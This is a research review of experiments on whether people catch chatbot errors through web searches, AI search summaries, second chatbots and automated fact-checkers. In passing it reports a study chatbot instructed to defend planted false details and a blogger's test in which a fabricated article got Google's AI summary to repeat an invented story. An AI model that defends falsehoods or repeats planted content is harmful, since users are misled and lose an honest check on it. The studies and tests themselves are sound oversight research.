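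The researchers drew both the chatbot's wrong answers and the two remaining options from misleading search results. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study. The chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, which passed the test in a more famous 2006 study. Several websites wrongly call the elephants the first. Wikipedia and some Reddit posts give magpies as the answer, based on a 2008 study.

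The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how accuracy varied with the number of pages people visited. The table shows the results as odds ratios. A figure of 1.10 would mean that people who made one standard deviation more visits (two or three extra pages, for ordinary websites) had 10% higher odds of choosing the correct answer.

| More visits to | Odds of a correct answer when the chatbot was right | Odds of a correct answer when the chatbot was wrong |
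|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | × 0.87 (p = .430) | × 1.08 (p = .585) |
| AI sources, such as another chatbot or an AI summary | × 1.70 (p = .019) | × 1.12 (p = .329) |

Visits to ordinary web pages did not predict accuracy in either case. A participant could reject the chatbot's wrong answer and still pick another wrong option, so the researchers also modelled whether people agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong. Visiting more web pages made no clear difference to how often they agreed (p = .499).

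Web searches could still be useful despite these results. The margin of error around the figure of 1.08 runs from about 0.82 to 1.43, which is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm. The number of pages is also a crude measure of checking, because someone who is lost may open more pages than someone who finds a clear answer at once. The researchers got the same results when they recorded only whether a person had visited any page, but that measure also doesn't distinguish a careful search from a careless one.

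The larger problem is that participants chose when to search. People probably search more when they are unsure, which is also when they are more often wrong. Searching could then improve their accuracy and still show no link with it, if it only brought them up to the level of people who were confident from the start. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who searches, as Nahar and colleagues did.

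The result for AI sources is correlational for the same reason. Yazan and colleagues also separated differences between people from differences between one person's questions. People who generally visited more AI sources were more accurate overall (p < .001), but the same person was no more accurate on questions for which they visited more AI sources than usual (p = .978). If the visits themselves had helped, accuracy should have risen on those questions. It seems more likely that people who consult a second AI differ from others in some way that also makes them more accurate.

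The table's bottom row gives only weak evidence that AI sources help more when the chatbot is right than when it is wrong. One p-value is below .05 and the other is well above it, but each compares one effect with zero rather than comparing the two effects with each other. In the model's units, the effect is 0.53 when the chatbot is right and 0.11 when it is wrong, with standard errors of 0.23 and 0.11. The difference is 0.42, with a standard error of about √(0.23² + 0.11²) = 0.25. This gives a p-value of roughly .10, so chance could easily have produced the difference. The calculation treats the two estimates as independent, which is only approximately true because the same people contributed to both.

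### Who checked

Most participants either checked nearly everything or checked nothing. Of the 199, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never visited any. The other 54 checked some answers but not others.

This doesn't match what participants said about themselves. When asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. If that instinct had helped them spot errors, they would have visited more web pages when the chatbot was wrong, but they did not visit significantly more (p = .922).

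Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of who checked. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary web pages and more likely to ask follow-up questions of the chatbot that had given the answer. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something participants had before the experiment, but they measured it after the six questions. By then, some of the people who checked had found several of the chatbot's errors and may have trusted it less as a result.

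Knowledge of terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" predicted accuracy when the chatbot was wrong (p = .012), but not whether people checked its answers. People who knew the terms may have read what they found more critically, or they may have been better informed.

Most people who began the survey quit after the introduction, which the researchers attribute to the browser extension. This may have skewed the sample, because people willing to install an extension may not check answers the way others do.

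### The effect of a friendly tone

Half of the participants used a warm chatbot, which gave the same answers as the neutral one but opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and closed by offering to explore the topic further. When the answer was wrong, the warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it (p = .030). Only seven participants mentioned the tone when explaining their decisions, and four of those viewed it negatively.

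As before, two almost equal effects fall on either side of an arbitrary significance threshold. The warm tone nearly doubled the odds of agreement with right answers (p = .057), but the researchers stress that its effect was significant only for wrong answers. The simpler reading is that friendliness makes people more willing to agree with a chatbot, whatever it tells them. The tone had no detectable effect on whether people opened web pages, so it seems to influence them when they weigh the answer against what they have found.

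### Why the two experiments differ

The wording of the query is unlikely to explain why searching helped in one experiment and showed no benefit in the other. Nahar and colleagues supplied a query, and the search button in the other experiment looked up the original question, so people in neither experiment had to base a query on the chatbot's mistake.

When nine searches in ten return a correct answer, a page that agrees with the chatbot is strong evidence that the chatbot is right, provided that few pages repeat its errors. Yazan and colleagues, however, chose errors that did appear in search results, so agreement was much weaker evidence. Their participants often said that they looked for agreement between sources. That is sensible for most questions, but here it could lead someone with a wrong answer to a website that repeated it. The researchers suspect that many people accepted a single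 agreeing source.

This is a likely reason for the conflict, but the experiments also differ in other ways. One assigned people to search, while the other only observed who searched. One collected ratings, while the other had people choose among four options, all of which had some support online. To isolate the effect of the search results, researchers would have to give people the same wrong answers and vary what the search returned.

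Neither experiment used errors in the proportions that chatbots produce. The first probably makes search checks look more effective than they are, and the second is close to a worst case for them. Results for near misses and copied errors should be closer to those of the second experiment, and results for invented details closer to those of the first.

### Answers that come with their sources

Many chatbots now link to sources, so users don't have to write a search query. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such links with 308 Americans. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model that was right half the time. Theta gave either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The sources were real and mostly accurate.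 The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

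Without sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, which is why the d′ values are negative. The researchers chose questions because most people get them wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

Sources improved discrimination, so people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, but barely changed the threshold for accepting an answer. Explanations mainly lowered that threshold, so people accepted more of both. A chatbot that gives an explanation along with its sources therefore protects people less from wrong answers than one that gives only sources.

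When answers came with sources and no explanation, people still accepted 68% of the wrong ones. One reason is that they opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had any, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and they opened a source for 64% of the answers that had any. Being watched may make people check more, and if so, supervised experiments overstate how much people normally check.

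When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source rejected its answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. This may be because more careful participants were more likely to open sources. The links mostly led to accurate and relevant pages, but people who opened them still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that easy access to good evidence is often not enough to make people reject a wrong answer.

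Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so people could have caught those errors without searching. For example, when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with these three answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier for some other reason. Still, most people evidently didn't check the answers for contradictions, which would have taken a few seconds.

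### Students checking chatbots

The closest match to the original news result comes from a very small study, *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses* (Huang and Hong, 2025). Huang and Hong recruited 15 people aged 22 to 27 at their own university, mostly from computing subjects. They judged ChatGPT's answers to 30 questions about Alzheimer's disease, first from their own knowledge and then with ten Google results beside each answer. Two of the 30 answers were wrong.

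With the search results, participants accepted more of the right answers, an average of 21.7 out of 28 (77%) instead of 19.6 (70%; p = .034). They also accepted more of the wrong ones, 1.47 out of 2 (73%) instead of 1.0 (50%; p = .052). Taken at face value, the search results made these people more trusting (the threshold fell from about −0.3 to −0.7) and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination fell from about 0.5 to 0.1).

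There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The figures for wrong answers rest on 30 judgements about two questions, and everyone saw the search results second, with no comparison group. The researchers also counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection. Of the 15 initial "rejections" of wrong answers, 12 were from people who weren't sure and only three were outright rejections. After participants saw the search results, the total fell to eight, so at least four of the seven lost rejections must have come from people who had been unsure and then accepted the wrong answer. The same thing happened in the American news experiments, where searching mostly moved people from "can't tell" to "true".

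The search results participants found help to explain this. One wrong answer was that tremor is common in Alzheimer's disease. The results mentioned tremor as a symptom of Parkinson's disease but did not explicitly state that Alzheimer's is different, and only three people rejected the answer after seeing them. This is a near miss in the sense used earlier. The other wrong answer was that people have recovered from Alzheimer's in rare cases, and nothing in the results clearly ruled that out.

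People who opened more links accepted fewer of the wrong answers (r = −0.63). With 15 people, that correlation is very uncertain, and more sceptical participants may have opened more links.

Engineering students in another study were far more suspicious. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 students four physics solutions by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The students accepted 7.9% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21.1% of the right ones. Mistakes were more common among students who used AI more often (p = .025).

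The study had no search condition, but it shows how well these students judged answers before any search. They could have improved by 21 points on the right solutions but by only 8 on the wrong ones, a similar imbalance to that of the students who checked news. So chatbot users don't always start out believing an answer, particularly when they know the subject and a researcher has just asked them whether the answer is right.

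Students can miss errors in an answer even when they know it contains some. *VArsity* (2025) describes a power-engineering class in which 30 students had to identify three mistakes in a solution by ChatGPT o1. Eleven found all three and seven found none. One student worked through the problem alone before looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and did not know how to continue. The student had confirmed the error without consulting a web page.

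### When a search engine is within reach

People who are given a search engine don't necessarily use it to check a chatbot's answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people from two universities a screen with the task on one side and a chatbot and a search engine on the other. One task was to plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 20 false details in the chatbot's suggestions, such as wrong admission prices and attractions that weren't in the city, and instructed the chatbot to defend them if anyone objected.

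Participants who let more of the false details through tended to copy whole paragraphs, five or six times a minute, without editing them. Those who let fewer through copied less and often revised what they had pasted. In another task, ranking survival equipment, some of the people who relied most on the chatbot did hesitate. To catch an error, they would have needed a source that didn't share it, but they took their doubts back to the chatbot, and one reported that it "convinced me".

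Liu and colleagues looked for habits that go with overreliance, and their main results don't compare people who used the search engine with people who didn't. Participants also had only 15 minutes per task, which would have discouraged them from checking 20 details one by one.

*Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025), a study of health questions, supports the same conclusion. Participants could use both a chat system and a web search engine. Some used the search engine to verify the chat system's answers, but many accepted them unchecked. Overall, 61.4% of participants' answers were correct, compared with 65% in an earlier study of the same tasks in which people had only a search engine. The small difference means little because the groups took part in separate studies, but having both tools did not greatly improve accuracy.

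People showed this reluctance even in the earliest experiments. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment, also led by Kim, in which people answered medical questions with or without an AI system and could consult other sources too. Those with the AI checked less. When they did search the web, they agreed with the AI less blindly and became more accurate, but overall, those with the AI still did worse than those without it. In an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people researched consumer products with either a language model or an ordinary search engine. Those with the language model tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where it was often wrong. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence about current chatbots, but people using newer models still tend to stop at the first answer.

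People report more checking than these experiments suggest. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users. Most said they verify answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking elsewhere or inspecting the sources, but that could include people who check only one answer in fifty. The researchers also interviewed eight users about labels that show how confident a chatbot is in its answer. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

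### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these experiments measures how often an ordinary search check confirms a chatbot's error and how often it catches one. A new experiment could measure both by combining the best features of these.

The experiment would start with a current chatbot's answers to questions that people had really asked. Experts would mark the wrong answers and sort them by kind of error. Each participant would judge a handful of answers as true, false or undecided, and give a probability. The researchers would then randomly pick some of those answers for the participant to look up on an ordinary search engine, using their own search terms. The participant would only think about the others, for the same length of time, and then judge all of them again. The answers they had only thought about would show how much people change their minds without a search,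 which the student news experiment could not show.

The experiment would need many wrong answers. Suppose that searching raises belief in wrong answers from 30% to 36%, about as much as it did for false news in the first American experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, the researchers would need roughly 960 independent judgements of wrong answers with a search and another 960 without. If one answer in 20 were wrong, as may be the case in everyday use, they would need more than 19,000 judgements in each condition. They could include extra wrong answers and adjust for this in the analysis, but participants who keep seeing errors will become suspicious. A reasonable compromise would be to give each person one wrong answer among ten and recruit more people.

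The number of different errors matters as much as the number of people. Two questions about Alzheimer's disease, or six about trivia, can't represent everything that chatbots get wrong, however many people answer them. Having a few participants judge each of a few hundred errors would be far more informative than having hundreds of participants judge the same few.

Researchers could tell whether search checks confirm more errors than they catch by measuring the share of wrong answers that people believed after looking them up. They could then tell whether searching does harm by comparing that share with the share people believed after only thinking about the answers.

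A second group should be free to choose which answers to look up. Comparing the two groups would show how much searching helps, separately from how well people decide when to search, which the evidence so far suggests they do poorly. The researchers should also save every query, results page and visited page. They could then tell whether a person who confirmed an error had found a page that repeated it, misread one that contradicted it, or never opened a page.

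## When the search results or the second opinion come from AI

Someone who checks a chatbot's answer may never compare it with anything a person wrote. The search page often opens with an AI summary, the chatbot supplies its own links, and a second chatbot is easy to consult. Any of these can expose an error, but only if it doesn't contain the same error.

### Why a check needs different weaknesses

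Suppose a chatbot and a second source each get 10% of questions wrong, and each question has three tempting wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions, and they will give the same wrong answer on only a third of those. A user who sees them agree can be 99.6% sure of the answer, up from 90% before the check.

If both sources took all their facts from the same website, they would always agree, and the user would still be only 90% sure. The middle column shows what happens if half of each source's errors come from a shared website and the rest are independent.

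| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the right answer | 81% | 85% | 90% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.3% | 5% | 10% |
| They disagree | 19% | 10% | 0% |
| Likelihood ratio of agreement | 27 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 99.6% | 94% | 90% |
| Share of the chatbot's errors that disagreement exposes | 97% | 49% | 0% |

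The two sources agree most often when their agreement is the weakest evidence that the answer is correct, so a user who can't see where the answers come from may well conclude that a useless check is the most reliable one.

When two independent sources in this example disagree, the chatbot is right only about half the time, so the user needs more evidence.

### How accurate AI summaries are

Google's Gemini model writes its search summaries, which are called AI Overviews. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. A summary appeared for 14% of all searches, but for 65% of those phrased as questions. People who check an answer by searching for their original question will therefore often see an AI summary.

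The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, which first appeared in The New York Times, describes a test of the overviews by the AI company Oumi on 4,326 difficult factual questions. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Google objected that some of the test's answer keys were wrong and that the questions were unlike real searches.

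Health advice is harder to grade. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and had a language model score the summaries against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The summaries earned 54% of the available points for accuracy. A summary could lose points for sounding too certain as well as for being wrong, so this doesn't mean that 46% of them were wrong. For some questions, the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the summaries for those questions contained one.

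Chatbots seem to handle false claims better than AI summaries do. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions about false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots left a story unchallenged least often, followed by ordinary search results and then AI summaries. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs.

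The comparison probably favours ordinary search results. NPR counted a results page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a page with one correction among several false reports passed. A user who opened only one link might still have missed the correction. All the stories were also false, so the test couldn't measure how often the chatbots would have wrongly rejected true ones.

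A summary is a doubtful check on an answer from Gemini, because a version of the same model wrote both. Summaries also overlap with the results below them. In the health study, they cited 44% of the top five results, so a user who reads a summary and then opens the first link may be reading the same evidence twice.

The results can still expose a bad summary. A man in Toronto who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died got a summary stating that there were no credible reports of his death. A Daily Mail headline about the death appeared directly below it.

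### Whether cited pages support the answer

A link to the AI's source lets a user check whether the AI misread or invented something. It helps much less when the AI copied a mistake, because the linked page contains the same mistake.

In Oumi's test, an AI summary said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The museum opened in May 1986. The summary cited a Facebook page with no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. A user who scanned the Wikipedia page for 1987 would have found it, and would have noticed the contradiction only by reading further.

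Three audits in 2026 measured how often the pages that Google's summaries cited supported their statements, with very different results.

| Audit | Statements with support | What counted as support |
|---|---|---|
| Oumi, February | 67% | The passages that the links pointed to |
| Xu and colleagues, March and April | 89% | Any page that the summary cited |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September | About 57% | A page cited for that statement |

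The definitions probably explain much of the spread. A statement could fail Oumi's test if its support was elsewhere on the cited page, and it could pass Xu and colleagues' test if the support was on a page cited for something else. The questions also differed. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health statements, but their sample included only 74 health summaries, all from trending searches. The questions in the health study averaged 44 words and often described a patient's situation. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

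In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 11% of statements failed, mostly because the cited pages did not contain them. A cited page contradicted the summary for 2.7% of all statements, and a user who opened that page could have caught the error. Some of the failures may be false alarms because the researchers did not read social media posts, but they calculate that at least 5% of statements would have failed anyway.

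Evidence on whether chatbots' own links support their statements is older. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of several language models with web access, in which between 50% and 90% of statements were not fully supported by the sources cited. Those models are now well out of date.

Missing support is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. In Oumi's February test, 56% of summaries with the right answer contained something their sources did not fully support, up from 37% in October. This measure is strict, though, since one unsupported side remark was enough for a summary to fail.

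Support from an answer's sources is not strong evidence that the answer is right, either. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how accurate a health summary was and how well its sources supported it. Taken literally, this means a supporting link is about as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one, a likelihood ratio of about 1. The true ratio is probably higher, because automated graders measured both accuracy and support imperfectly, which can hide a real relationship. The researchers also compared whole summaries, while a user usually wants to check one statement.

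The summaries most often lacked links when a mistake could do the most harm. About 18% of the summaries for high-risk health questions cited nothing, compared with 6% for low-risk ones.

### Asking a second chatbot

Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted more AI sources were more accurate, though consulting more sources may not have been the reason. A second chatbot can help less if it often repeats the first one's mistakes.

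*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, tested on questions that mostly had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them.

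Faulty questions could explain some of this. If an answer key is wrong, good models will give the same right answer, and the test will count it as a shared error.

In the example above, raising the chance of a matching wrong answer from 33% to 60% would hardly matter if the two models erred on different questions. A user who saw them agree could still be 99.3% sure the answer was right. The greater danger is that models tend to get the same questions wrong. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation questions and measured how closely their patterns of right and wrong answers matched. The correlations ran from about 0.38 to 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

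If the correlation is 0.5, two chatbots that are each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. If they gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, an answer they agreed on would be right about 96% of the time, and the second chatbot would contradict about two-thirds of the first one's errors. This is a rough estimate because it combines results from different tests, but it suggests that a second chatbot is a useful check, though considerably weaker than an independent one.

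Adding more chatbots soon stops helping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models that judged the work of other AI systems. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, which made the ten worth only about 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same figure, where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation:

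effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With that correlation, even a thousand judges would provide less information than five independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate models.

The highest correlation comes from forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so this figure probably overstates how often chatbots share mistakes about settled facts.

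The wording of a question can also carry an error from one chatbot to the next. When Suzgun and colleagues gave models questions containing a false detail, the models tended to look for information that fitted it. Even Gemini 3 Pro, which detected the false details most often, accepted them 20% of the time. Giving the second chatbot the original question is therefore safer than asking it about the first one's answer.

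Users can also stay independent of the AI by deciding what they think before they see its answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. In one method, a person and an AI judged each case separately, and a second person settled any disagreement. This method was right about 4.5 percentage points more often than having one person decide with the AI's advice.

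However, the separate method let more of the AI's errors through. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. People who had reached the right answer alone and then saw wrong AI advice kept their own answer 80% of the time. The separate method was still more accurate overall because the AI was usually right, and the second person accepted its correct answers far more often.

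### AI-written pages in the search results

A user who avoids AI summaries and second chatbots may still end up reading AI text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) gave 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity. A program that detects AI-written text classed about 16% of the pages these tools cited as AI-generated. Such pages can be accurate, and the detector can make mistakes. But a page that a language model wrote from memory may contain the same errors as the answer the user is checking.

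In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, the search consultant Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity for industry news in 2025. It told her about a "Perspective" update that Google had supposedly made to its ranking system that September, but there had been no such update. Both pages it cited were AI-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs. The story spread to other websites, and ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries later presented it as fact. A user who followed Perplexity's links, searched Google and asked ChatGPT would have found the claim supported each time, possibly by sources that all traced back to the same fabrication.

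To test how easily a false story could get into AI answers, Ray published an AI-written article on her own blog in January 2026 about another invented update, adding that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI summary was repeating the story, although no other site had reported it. ChatGPT repeated it too, but with a note that it did not match Google's official announcements. Google attributes such failures to data voids and says it is working to stop summaries from appearing in these cases.

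Ordinary search results can contain the same error as the AI summary. Search Engine Journal also covered a newsletter writer who noticed that his AI tool had made up information about a Google update and published it anyway to see whether anyone would object. His article reached the first page of results for "Google March update 2026", and the AI summary presented its contents as fact. A searcher would have seen a web page that agreed with the summary because it was the summary's source.

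Chatbots also draw on text written by other companies' models. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers*, ChatGPT has used Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's models write and edit, as a source. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that its content has also appeared in Claude's answers.

### Fact-checkers that search for themselves

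Some programs do the whole search check. The browser extension in *Verify as You Go* (2026) uses a language model to reduce a page to its key claim and write a Google query for it. The model labels each search result as supporting, contradicting or unrelated to the claim, then weighs the results to reach a verdict.

A long chatbot answer contains many claims, so a checker has to split it up first. Google DeepMind's SAFE, from 2024, broke answers into single facts and searched Google for each one. *JointCQ* (2025) describes a system that turns each claim into its own search query. Because these queries come from the claims, they can have the same weakness as a person's search for "internet access human right 2000".

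Splitting an answer into separate facts can also lose some of its claims. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split Google's summaries this way, and two people checked its work on 100 summaries. Fewer than 2% of the facts it listed were faulty, but it missed about 17% of the facts in the summaries, and any errors among those would have gone unchecked. Checking facts one by one also can't reveal misleading omissions.

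These programs vary in whether they recognise true claims better than false ones. Factcheck-Bench, a 2023 test, found that the checkers of the time struggled to identify false claims in ChatGPT's answers. By contrast, the program in the health study disagreed with human reviewers on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those cases it rejected a statement that the reviewers considered supported. That program judged only whether a page supported a statement, which is a narrower task than deciding whether the statement is true.

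Political claims are even harder to check. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to reproduce the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checker that rates claims on a six-point scale. Without web search or other help, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 on a measure that gives each of the six ratings equal weight. Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's own articles were online.

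When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose to 0.90. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the higher score mostly shows that a model can find the right fact-check and copy its conclusion. The low scores also make the models look weaker than they are, because confusing "true" with "mostly true" counts as an error. The newest models in the study date from early 2025.

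### What people do with an AI's verdict

An accurate fact-checker is useful only if people's judgements improve when they read its verdicts. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested this with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines. Some participants saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which had no web search. Its verdicts were lopsided:

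| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

ChatGPT judged the headlines much as the Swiss and Italian students judged strange news before they searched.

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve it. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who had to read them than among people who saw no fact-checks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

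Nearly all of the benefit from human fact-checks came from true headlines, which people believed about 16 points more often. Belief in false headlines barely changed. ChatGPT didn't provide that benefit because it so rarely confirmed a true headline. It also made some judgments worse. Belief fell by about 13 points for true headlines it called false and rose by 9 points for false headlines it was unsure about, evidently because some readers took "unsure" as a reason to believe them.

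Chatbots that search the web should have largely overcome this weakness. The ones that Suzgun and colleagues tested answered most questions about the same day's news correctly, so they should rarely be unsure about a true headline in the national press.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which 67 people judged news headlines with pictures, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that searched the web, and judged them again. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average. But the chatbot was built to persuade people of the right answer, and the researchers had removed the six of 55 items that it misjudged. The experiment therefore shows that people will follow an AI that is right, but it did not test whether they would notice the AI's errors.

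The participants also judged new items without help. By the fourth week, their accuracy on these had fallen by 15.3%, mainly because they had become worse at recognising fakes.

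## What search checks contribute to human oversight

A search check can catch an error only if someone runs it, so how much search checks add to human oversight depends on how many chatbot answers people look up in everyday life, which answers they choose, and what they conclude from the results.

### How often people check

Of the 1,000 American AI users whom Warren and colleagues surveyed in May 2025, 14 said they always verify chatbots' answers, 39 said they never do, and the rest said they check some of the time. Ryser and colleagues cite two less encouraging surveys. KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and EY found that fewer than a third of users regularly verified what AI told them.

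Many people say they open the links that come with AI answers. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 33% of those who had seen AI answers in their search results said they always or often click the links. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* puts the figure at 42% among people who get news from chatbots. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, describes a British study by the pollster Ipsos in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through.

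Browsing records show far fewer clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked on one of the summary's sources in 1% of visits and on an ordinary result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on a result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for each person's habits and the form of the query, but the summaries were not randomly assigned.

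If a third of people clicked a link in just half of the summaries they saw, and everyone else never clicked, the click rate would be about 17%. The surveys covered other countries and dates, but those differences can hardly explain a gap between 17% and 1%, so people probably overstate how much they click.

Still, the 1% figure does not measure how often people check answers. Most searches need no checking, and the researchers recorded only the next page a person visited and the first three sources in each summary. Someone who doubted a summary and ran a second search would not have counted as clicking. People also click for reasons other than checking. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 44% of the chatbot news users who click through do so to verify facts.

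Studies of chatbots also find little checking. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest click rate of the systems tested, at about 12%. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) describes a diary study with only seven instances of ChatGPT users checking whether information was accurate, four against what they already knew and three against another source. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. Users visibly checked facts in 8.7% of them, and in only 5.5% of those that produced something like a document or an app. Anthropic could not see checks made in another browser tab.

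The calculation below assumes that people look up 40% of answers on the web. Together, the figures above suggest that the true share is lower, though none of them measures it.

### Which answers people check

Someone who checks only some answers needs a way to choose them. Warren and colleagues asked people whether they check only answers that seem obviously false, and the average response was close to neutral (3.12 on a five-point scale). Checking only those answers catches clumsy errors but misses fluent ones. Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues opened no more web pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

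In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 Americans were only slightly more suspicious of wrong chatbot answers than of right ones. Each participant saw one answer about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong answers included advice to water the plant every day and to take up to 7,400 mg of the drug, when the correct answer gave a maximum of 2,400 mg. On a five-point accuracy scale, participants rated the right answers 3.78 on average and the wrong ones 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations.

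Users whose suspicion separated right from wrong answers by only 0.16 standard deviations would do barely better than chance at choosing which answers to check. If one answer in ten were wrong and they checked the 40% they found most suspicious, they would check about 46% of the wrong answers and 39% of the right ones. This estimate may understate how well people can tell answers apart, because each participant rated only one answer and people use rating scales differently.

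Better instincts would help, but mostly with errors that users already doubt. For example, if users saw 50 clumsy errors and 50 fluent ones, and checked 70% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the fluent ones, they would check 40 in all. If those checks caught 80% of the clumsy errors and 40% of the fluent ones, users would catch 30 errors. But 28 of those would be clumsy errors that they might have rejected anyway, and they would miss 48 of the 50 fluent errors.

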